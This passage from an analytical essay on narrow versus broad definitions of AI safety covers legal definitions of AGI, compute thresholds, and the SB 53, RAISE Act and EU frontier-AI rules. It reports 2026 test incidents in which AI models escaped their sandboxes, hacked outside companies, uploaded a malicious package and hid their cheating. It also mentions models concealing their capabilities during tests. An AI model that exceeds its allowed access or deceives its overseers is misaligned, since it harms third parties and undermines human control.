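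In 2026 several AI models entered outside systems while their developers were testing them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which the company had told Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and the Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

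These cases make present and future risk harder to separate. Some of the most capable existing models acted outside the limits their developers intended and entered other people's systems. That kind of failure is no longer speculative in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, because we know the risk isn't zero. Their hope that early tests will catch unreliable systems also looks weaker when the tests expose outsiders to harm.

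Catastrophic misalignment is still speculative, however. The break-ins caused nothing close to a catastrophe, and they don't show that a model would seize power or resist being switched off. A badly configured network is an ordinary engineering fault. Under a strict narrow definition, the break-ins are only warnings of a safety failure, and people can dispute what they are warnings of, whereas the broad definition counts the break-ins themselves as safety failures.

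### Learning from smaller harms

Studying small failures should help prevent large ones as well, if the two are similar. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that many catastrophic risks are larger versions of harms that researchers already study. AI that undermines elections, for example, could eventually leave people permanently without political power. They also point out that technical work is easier to do and to evaluate on systems that already exist.

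*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harms of today's AI could worsen other existential risks, even if nobody ever builds a misaligned AGI. For instance, a public that no longer trusts official information might respond badly to a pandemic. The paper proposes mechanisms for such effects but leaves estimates of their likelihood to later work.

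In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) thinks AI safety standards could develop in a similar way to aviation's, which grew over decades from simple inspections into strict airworthiness rules as engineers learned from failures. She uses this history to answer the common objection that fixes for present systems won't work on a superintelligence, though she accepts that AI poses fundamentally different problems.

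Aviation investigators could learn from crashes because they were still alive afterward to study the wreckage. If humanity gets only one chance with a superintelligence, as Swoboda and colleagues suggest, nobody could learn this way from the disaster that supporters of the narrow definition fear most. Learning from incidents works better for dangers with smaller precedents, such as cyberattacks, and developers were able to learn from the 2026 break-ins, which did fairly little damage. Developers can also learn more from some small harms than from others. Studying a biased lending program may show them a lot about bad training data but very little about whether a model would deceive its testers.

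### Do the two causes compete for attention?

Supporters of the narrow definition fear that if "AI safety" covers every harm, work on preventing extinction will get lost among other projects. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants one name for stopping AI from killing everyone and another for making banks' algorithms lend fairly, since "it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently". Yudkowsky guesses that some researchers on AI bias are widening the term to end the effort to prevent extinction.

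Sharing a name needn't cause this confusion. Medicine includes both cancer and acne, and doctors don't mix them up. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini also want the two groups to publish at the same conferences, and they think AI companies shouldn't have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. Merging teams makes dilution more likely, because a merged team has one budget and one manager to decide how to spend it.

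The AI Futures Project argues that work on catastrophe is already neglected. It reports that papers on concerns such as bias and fairness outnumber those on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major AI conferences. Roytburg and Miller, by contrast, found almost equal numbers of pure safety and pure ethics papers. Both counts could be right, because Roytburg and Miller's safety keywords covered far more than catastrophe. The imbalance also doesn't prove that research on bias has taken people away from research on extinction, since it may have grown without doing so.

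Critics of the narrow definition, by contrast, complain that talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how people discuss risk in public, quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this complaint on 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group that saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York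 Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up likelihood and impact, so in the second experiment they instead asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The third experiment included all three questions.

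The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risk, raising the capability rating for such risks by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The headlines don't appear to have distracted people from immediate harms, because the capability rating for those harms didn't fall. It rose by 0.18 in the first experiment, and a smaller rise in the third wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Participants in the third experiment thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whatever they had read.

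One result pointed towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though after correction this narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.051). The third experiment found no such drop. That is reassuring but not decisive, because the third experiment had no British participants and asked people to rate every outcome, whereas the second asked about only one of each type. Hoes and Gilardi's conclusion that they found no consistent evidence of distraction is therefore better supported than the unqualified claim in their title.

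The experiments also can't show what happens to budgets and legislation. Someone filling in a survey can rate two dangers nine out of ten, but a funder can't spend the same million dollars on both, and a legislature has limited time to debate bills. The participants were members of the public who read a few headlines, while the complaint is often about officials, funders and companies who hear the same message for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly counts the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

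Swoboda and colleagues examine these institutional effects more directly by breaking the distraction argument into four claims: that talk of existential risk increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future. For each, they ask whether the effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract from present harms. They find little support for the argument. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this better than fear of extinction does.

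On legislation, Swoboda and colleagues note that California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one about catastrophic risk. That evidence is out of date, because California enacted SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk, the following year. Still, one such law doesn't show that legislators neglected anything else. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real, for example when developers must decide whether to put effort into removing biased material from training data. Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's coauthors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which has long campaigned on existential risk.

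### Safetywashing

Companies might also use the narrow definition to look responsible. Harding and Kirk-Giannini warn of "safety-washing", in which a developer talks about distant catastrophes while resisting rules that would change how it does business now. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson note in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023) that major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that deal with harm from current products.

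Swoboda and colleagues doubt that companies gain much by warning that their products might end civilisation, because that is a risky way to avoid regulation. They also cite a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers that restrictive agreements kept employees from taking safety concerns to regulators, which suggests the company was trying to limit talk of risk in general. Neither side offers much more than examples. A company could also misuse the broad definition by publicising its work on polite chatbots while saying little about what its strongest model can do. Companies can easily make vague promises under either definition, so preventing safetywashing probably requires duties specific enough for an outsider to check.

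### One agency or several?

Albergotti argues for the narrow definition, or at least a narrower one, on practical grounds. He compares AI safety to the work of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which protects workers from physical harm and would struggle if it also had to prevent discrimination, check the safety of every product and cut carbon emissions. He argues that no agency can deal with every effect of AI, and that the people guarding against bioweapons shouldn't also be checking whether image generators show enough ethnic diversity.

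Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, replied in the same article that AI safety had always included a mix of issues and that Britain's institute was the one trying to narrow it. She cited a speech that Vice President Kamala Harris gave during the 2023 British summit. In it, Harris called on governments to address "the full spectrum of AI risk" (Chen, 2023, *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*).

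Nelson's reply is about history and American policy and doesn't address the point about capacity. A better answer is that many agencies can share a broad field. The United States already has one agency for workplace injuries and another for discrimination at work, without having to decide which problem is the real one.

Albergotti's analogy also supports less than he suggests. The workplace agency deals with one kind of harm at every size, from a crushed finger to an explosion. The comparison is a good reason to separate physical danger from discrimination, but not to limit AI safety to catastrophes.

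### Political opposition

Treating contested social issues as safety issues may also expose the whole field to party politics. Albergotti reports that someone who attended a White House advisory committee meeting worried that people would come to associate AI safety with what conservatives call "woke AI". Nelson, who argues for the broad definition, notes that work on teenagers' mental health, fraud against older people and the surveillance of workers has some support in both parties.

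Later events only partly confirmed the worry that including bias in AI safety would expose work on catastrophic harm to party politics. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute in 2025, it dropped bias from the institute's remit but kept the work on biological weapons and cyberattacks. If party politics contributed to that decision, it ended the institute's work on bias but not its work on catastrophic harm.

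The narrow definition also creates opposition. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh warn that people who don't believe predictions of existential disaster may resist safety measures justified by those predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor describe such resistance in the dispute over California's earlier AI safety bill. Some opponents were companies protecting their interests, but others were scholars who thought the state was restricting people's freedom on the basis of a belief that reasonable people could reject.

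Kasirzadeh suggests starting with observable failures, because people who will never agree on the odds of extinction can still agree that self-driving cars should obey the speed limit. She accepts that talk of extinction attracts attention and money, but thinks it does damage once it crowds out other research or erodes public trust.

Doubt about the size of the risk needn't turn into opposition, though. Field surveyed 111 people who work on or study AI. Of these, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those figures total 120%, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Only a tenth of the people contacted took part, so the exact proportions may not hold for experts in general.

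The definition also affects who gets to set the terms of AI safety. Lazar and Nelson argue in *AI safety on whose terms?* that the prevailing technical agenda can't answer the most important questions, and that only a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies AI together with the people and institutions around it, can limit the dangers. A narrow definition gives most influence to people who can assess the most advanced models, many of whom work for the companies that build them. A broad one gives job applicants, patients and trade unions a stronger claim to be heard. These groups may know about harms that developers have never considered, but they would still have to decide with everyone else whether to fund project A or project B.

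## Can a law apply only to AGI or superintelligence?

A legislator who defines AI safety narrowly has to turn "very capable AI" into a test that a company can apply to itself before it trains or sells a model. Several recent bills name superintelligence, but a company can't tell in advance whether its next model will be superintelligent. In practice, whether a law covers a company therefore depends largely on a measurable proxy, such as computation.

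### What a legal definition has to do

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) derives six requirements for legal definitions from European and American law. A definition must not include cases the law has no reason to regulate (over-inclusiveness) or miss cases the law should cover (under-inclusiveness). It must be precise enough to give a clear answer, and people without expert knowledge should be able to understand it. It should also be practicable, so that officials can apply it with little effort and the information they usually have, and flexible enough to accommodate technical progress.

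Some of these requirements are binding. EU law must be proportionate to its aim, and people must be able to find out what it requires of them. The US Supreme Court held in 1926 that a law violates due process if people "of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning". American courts apply this vagueness doctrine most strictly when the penalty is prison.

The requirements often conflict. A numerical threshold is precise, but technical progress can make it obsolete within a few years. A standard such as "as intelligent as a person" won't go out of date so quickly, but nobody agrees on how to measure it.

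Schuett doubts that any definition of general intelligence would be precise enough for a law about AGI. He suggests that legislators instead define abilities that could lead to AGI, such as recursive self-improvement, which he defines as "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance". This definition is over-inclusive by his own test, because it covers a chess program that improves by playing against itself.

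### Defining AGI by its outcome

Some campaigners want to ban AGI and define it as any AI that could lead to human extinction. Hernandez (2025), a corporate lawyer, argues in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome* that such a ban would fail because a rule defined by extinction can't apply until extinction has happened, when nobody would be left to enforce it. She wants the law to prohibit the steps that lead to extinction instead. European data protection law already works this way, since regulators can fine a company for poor security even if nobody has stolen any data.

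She also expects companies to exploit any vagueness. Multinationals routinely avoid taxes in ways that stop just short of illegal evasion, and she guesses that they achieve about 80% of what the law was meant to prevent. Society can survive that level of tax avoidance, but might not survive an AGI ban that companies had "80% avoided". If the penalty is only a fine, a company can treat it as a business expense.

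Her model is nuclear arms control, which sets thresholds of 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry a 500 kg payload 300 km. She suggests possible thresholds for AI, as illustrations only, such as a system's ability to copy itself without help, acquire resources on a large scale, or deceive people systematically.

Her argument about timing proves less than she thinks. "Could lead to extinction" describes a risk, and the law often punishes people for creating risks. Drunk driving is an offence even if the driver gets home safely. But many countries define that offence by a blood-alcohol limit, because otherwise every case would involve an argument over what counts as "driving dangerously after a drink". This supports her practical conclusion that a ban needs something an official can measure beforehand.

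The nuclear comparison is also slightly imperfect. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bans the spread of nuclear weapons without defining them, and inspectors use a figure of 8 kg of plutonium to plan their checks. That figure is useful because physicists know roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs.

One of Hernandez's readers objected that most proposals he had seen for an AGI ban already limit computation or chips. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, for example, proposes forbidding people to own more than eight top-of-the-line AI chips without oversight. Hernandez conceded that her claim had probably been too broad and that she had been thinking mainly of how advocates talk.

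Another reader wanted to start with a deliberately broad definition and narrow it as knowledge improves, because waiting for the right one loses time. A third wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that everything counts as AGI unless it is a "verifiably incapable system", for instance because its developers trained it only on protein structures. Someone objected that by the same logic a glass of tap water would be a nuclear weapon until proven otherwise. The reply was that simple rules can clear most harmless things, since nothing lighter than a kilogram or made of wood is a nuclear bomb. But such rules depend on knowing the critical mass, and nobody knows the equivalent for AGI.

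The US ban on "assault weapons" shows that a precise rule can still fail to achieve its purpose. According to one commenter, the law relied largely on whether a gun looked military, while more powerful hunting rifles stayed legal. A lawyer working in Tokyo questioned whether precision is needed. He thought an AI authority could work like Japan's tax authority, which keeps the legal limits vague, publishes guidance, and then decides for itself when a company has broken the spirit of the law. Hernandez replied that companies would move their riskiest projects to countries with looser rules.

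The Japanese approach might work for a licensing agency that companies consult regularly, but it would be much harder to defend in an American criminal court, where the vagueness doctrine applies.

### Bills that name superintelligence

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a US Senate bill by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has all three of these characteristics. It can work autonomously for long stretches towards broad goals, it can match or exceed people "across most domains or tasks", and it could change its own functions in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control". AI that people can easily modify to have all three also counts.

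The bill's definition of superintelligence is full of hedges, but it has little effect on who must comply. The duties fall on anyone who develops a system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whether or not it is anywhere near superintelligent. The definition matters only when the Department of Energy, which would run the testing programme, assesses whether AI might reach superintelligence and proposes how the government should respond. The senators introduced the bill on 29 September 2025, and it was referred to a committee that day. As of June 2026, LegisLetter, a website that tracks legislation, listed no later action.

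Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence itself. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, released before the full text, defines it as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill, introduced on 23 September 2026, covers a system that outperforms people in most domains or tasks. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also describes AI that "exceeds" human cognition. If these accounts follow the text exactly, the summary's definition includes AI that only equals people, which is AGI under the Singapore glossary, but the bill's definition does not.

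The clause about disempowering humanity is close to the outcome definition that Hernandez criticises, although it refers to an ability and so could apply before any disaster. That ability would be hard to prove, because nobody can safely run a test in which an AI overthrows a government. The bill avoids her worry about fines, since violators could face up to 20 years in prison. But the threat of prison makes it more important for developers to know in advance what counts as a crime.

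Ordinary usage won't help much in defining "superintelligence" for a law. Roll Call reports that President Trump told the United Nations he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake.

Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers the bill unlikely to pass soon in the Republican-controlled Congress, which has struggled to agree on much milder rules. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports that legislators in Britain have a bill with the same aim. By contrast, the *Section-by-Section Summary* of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a federal discussion draft, uses terms from California's law, defining "frontier model" and "large frontier developer".

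### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

The best-known contract to mention AGI, OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, let one party interpret the term even though billions of dollars depended on it. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board could decide when the company had achieved this, and Microsoft's licence would then not cover any such system.

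The companies gradually moved away from that wording. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that they had also agreed on a financial test that defined AGI as systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits. This is easier to check, but it measures commercial success, so a very profitable search engine could pass.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and they extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 even if AGI came sooner. In April 2026, seven years into their partnership, they completed the switch from a definition of AGI to fixed dates by agreeing that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would run until 2030 whatever progress its technology made.

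### Training compute

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the most common stand-in for capability. A developer can estimate it before training starts:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it is trained on. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, was about this size.

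The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has the high-impact capabilities that create systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the provider can argue otherwise. Sanders and Casar's temporary pause on advanced AI also starts at 10²⁵ operations, while California's SB 53 and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill use 10²⁶. The table shows how small changes in a training plan affect coverage.

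| Training plan | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Same model, less data | 400 billion | 4 trillion | 9.6 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Same model, more data | 400 billion | 45 trillion | 1.08 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| Small model | 30 billion | 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

A compute threshold is very precise and practicable. A company knows months ahead whether its plan will exceed it, and an inspector can check this against the company's hardware records. But compute measures effort, and two developments have made effort a less reliable indicator of capability.

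One is reasoning at run time. Many models now write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and they often do better on hard problems when they write more. Our 400-billion-parameter model performs roughly 8 × 10¹¹ operations for each token it produces, so an answer with 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 8 × 10¹⁶. A billion such answers would take 8 × 10²⁵ operations, more than twice as many as training the model, and none of these operations count towards a training threshold. California does count the computation used to teach a model to reason, but this training can be cheap. One of Hernandez's commenters noted that university researchers added reasoning to an existing model for under $5,000, about four months after OpenAI announced its first reasoning model.

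The other is distillation, in which a small "student" model is trained on the outputs of a large "teacher". The small model in the table could acquire many of the large one's skills this way while staying well below both thresholds. The EU's AI Act partly addresses this, because its preamble counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data toward the threshold. If the 400-billion-parameter teacher generated all 15 trillion of the student's training tokens, that alone would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations and put the student over the EU's threshold. But if the teacher generated only 1 trillion, it would add just 8 × 10²³, and the student would stay below.

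A fixed compute threshold also becomes less accurate over time. Better training methods let developers build equally capable models with fewer operations, so some dangerous models fall below the threshold. Cheaper chips let ordinary companies train models above it. A pause at 10²⁵ operations would already cover new models no larger than Llama 3.1, which few people now consider close to the frontier. Legislators can provide for updates, but the process may be slow. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it.

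### Tested capabilities

A law could instead cover models based on what they can do in tests. This is closest to what supporters of the narrow definition care about and to what Hernandez recommends. Sanders and Casar take a similar approach by banning systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify the system's own functions.

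Critics reply that this bans too much. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, argues that AI already in use has the banned traits by the sponsors' account. Sanders's announcement gave some evidence for this. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that it referred to an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face. The agents also tried to hide their cheating, which looks very much like a capacity to deceive humans.

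The objection is right about the wording. A chatbot that bluffs well at poker can deceive a person, and "deceive humans" has no numerical threshold like 8 kg. Schuett rates capabilities as precise, but his main example is whether a machine can physically affect its surroundings, which usually has a yes-or-no answer. Deception and autonomy come in degrees, so a legislator would have to specify the task, the success rate, and the tools and time the model gets. The same model may fail with a simple prompt and pass when given a search engine and a hundred tries.

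That lets a company easily evade the test by running it badly. The model might also hide what it can do, which the Hawley-Blumenthal bill includes under "scheming". Outside testers with full access would reduce both problems. Timing is harder to fix. Nobody can test a model before it exists, so a developer may learn that a system is banned only after building it. Testing partway through training helps, but it can't give the advance notice that a compute estimate does.

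A legal threshold based on capabilities should stay useful longer than one based on training compute, because a model that can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent is just as dangerous whether its training took 10²⁶ operations or 10²³. But individual capability tests stop being useful as models learn the answers or every new model passes, so a regulator would need to replace them regularly.

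### The developer's size or spending

A developer's revenue and spending are easier to audit than its model's intelligence. SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold counts a developer's affiliates, so a company can't escape the heavier duties just by moving its model to a subsidiary. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used spending instead, and covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computation for training frontier models. It also counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if training the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Later amendments replaced the spending test with a revenue test like California's.

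Revenue is a reasonable way to spare small firms, but it is a poor measure of danger. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. A revenue test would exempt a company like this from the heavier duties even if it built superintelligence.

A spending test would cover it, though companies could still dispute how to divide the cost of a data centre among several projects. Spending thresholds also get stricter over time, since $100 million buys more computation each year. Revenue thresholds depend less on technology, but they cover more firms as the market grows, including some with unremarkable models.

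### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, proposed a test that combines three properties: autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing them well). A system's tier, from zero to three, is the number of these properties in which it is strong, and the rules become stricter with each tier. A system strong in all three is AGI.

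The scheme distinguishes systems that a compute threshold would treat the same. A program that predicts protein structures is strong only in intelligence, however much computation went into it. A chatbot that answers expert questions is general and intelligent, but not autonomous if a person reads each answer before acting. The scheme also fits Schuett's recommendation to combine several elements in a definition to reduce over-inclusiveness.

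Someone still has to decide what "strong" means, and the three properties don't always belong to the model. An engineer can make the chatbot autonomous by writing software that feeds its answers back to it and lets it use a computer. A developer could therefore sell the model in a lower tier and leave customers to add the autonomy. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill and Sanders and Casar's summary address this by covering systems that people can "easily" modify, but people could still dispute what counts as easy.

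More commercial agents would also reach the AGI tier over time, because the standard for "strong" is based on human performance and stays fixed while AI improves. That may be the intention, but a law drafted for a few extreme systems could end up covering a large industry. Aguirre uses computation to define a further tier above AGI, which he would prohibit for the time being. It begins at 10²⁷ operations in training or 10²⁰ operations per second when the model runs. The limit on running speed partly addresses run-time reasoning, which training thresholds don't cover.

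### Is "AI system" any easier to define?

Laws based on the broad definition don't need to specify how capable an AI must be, but they still need to define AI. Schuett finds that the existing definitions he surveyed include too much, exclude some dangerous systems and are too vague. Defining AI by success at achieving goals, for example, would exclude a self-driving car that can't reliably recognise pedestrians. Drafters may take little care over the definition when nothing depends on it. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill defines an AI system as "a particular model, program, or tool within the field of artificial intelligence".

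The EU took more care over its definition. Under the AI Act, an AI system is roughly a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) notes that legislators aligned this definition with that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The paper recommends drawing the boundary where legal obligations begin.

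The definition depends mostly on the word "infers," which is hard to apply to simple software. In February 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines that exclude basic data processing and some uses of linear and logistic regression, although regression also learns patterns from data. A bank that scores borrowers with logistic regression might therefore argue that it has no AI system.

Still, this vagueness causes less trouble than vagueness about superintelligence. Schuett called the term "AI" in the Commission's 2021 proposal an "empty shell", because a list of techniques and a list of high-risk uses determined what the proposal covered. The final Act dropped the list of techniques but kept the list of uses. The maker of our hiring program mainly has to ask whether it screens job applicants, which any manager can answer. If a court wrongly decides that a simple scoring formula isn't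 AI, rejected applicants can still sue under discrimination law. But if a court wrongly decides that a system isn't superintelligent, it might have no chance to correct the mistake.

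## What must developers do under laws aimed at the most capable models?

The main frontier laws (California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act's rules on systemic risk) apply once a training run passes a compute threshold, whether or not the model is AGI. Companies already sell models above that threshold. When legislators write the narrow definition of AI safety into law, it therefore covers commercial products that might contribute to a catastrophe, even if they are far from superintelligence. Developers mostly have to plan for disasters, publish or file the plan, and tell the authorities when something goes wrong. None of the three laws requires a licence to release a model.

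### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 2026, concerns only catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of a kind the law lists.

The law doesn't count a fall in share prices as property damage, so a cyberattack that took $5 billion off a bank's market value but destroyed only $100 million of property would stay below the threshold. It also excludes risk from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, such as in a library.

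The main document is the frontier AI framework, which only developers with revenue above $500 million must write. It must describe how the developer decides that a capability is dangerous, which safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it responds to incidents. It must also explain how the developer protects the model's weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run the model. The framework covers models used only internally, including the risk that one gets around human oversight. The developer must follow its framework, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with reasons.

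Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. A smaller developer's report needs little more than basic product information, such as the release date, languages, intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact the developer. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models, normally every three months.

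Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A loss of control that injures one person counts as an incident, which is a much lower threshold than the one for catastrophic risk. In most cases somebody has to be hurt, so SB 53 generally requires no report if thieves steal a model's weights and no injury follows. The main exception to the injury requirement is a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

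The law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of these incidents. A developer can't punish them for telling the Attorney General, federal officials or their managers about a breach or a serious danger, and it can't use contracts to silence them. If an employee shows that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. Other staff have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

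Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation and apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under SB 53.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the last amendments aligned some key definitions with California's but left the deadline for reporting incidents at 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days.

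New York's Department of Financial Services will house a new office to run the law and can write detailed rules under it. According to the law firm Davis Polk, all frontier developers will have to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents to the department. Large developers will have further duties, including filing a statement with the department before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. Privately held companies must include ownership details in that statement. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* adds that large developers will share the department's costs of administering these disclosures. California has no such registration or fee.

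The legislature gave up some protections to reach a deal. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* lists outside audits and whistleblower protection among the provisions missing from the final text, which also sets lower fines than the original proposal. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, large developers that fail to report, or that make false statements, face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state's attorney general can sue for these penalties, but injured members of the public can't sue under the Act.

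### The EU's rules on systemic risk

The EU's rules cover smaller models and more kinds of harm. They apply to any provider that puts a general-purpose model with systemic risk on the European market, whatever the provider's revenue. The European Commission can also designate models below the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations as having systemic risk.

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack.

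The Act gives little detail on how to do any of this. Independent experts therefore drew up a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show it some other way.

The Code's Safety and Security chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. SB 53 has no equivalent of the last. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. They write a safety framework and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, explaining why they consider its remaining risks acceptable. They normally have to bring in independent evaluators too.

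The Code's deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm. A provider has two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

A provider that breaks the European rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, several hundred times California's maximum for one violation.

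| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; Commission's enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| **Harm that counts** | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Key definitions aligned with California's | Large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society, with no minimum number of deaths |
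| **Companies covered** | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers active in New York; heavier duties set by revenue | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| **Documents** | Published framework, transparency report, regular summary of internal risks | Published framework, transparency report, statement to the regulator | Framework and model report for the AI Office |
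| **Tests** | Those the developer's own framework describes | Risk assessment by large developers; no outside audit | Model evaluation and adversarial testing; normally outside evaluators under the Code |
| **Incident deadline** | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code |
| **Whistleblowers** | Protection for staff who manage these risks | None in the final Act | EU whistleblower directive; no retaliation under the Code |
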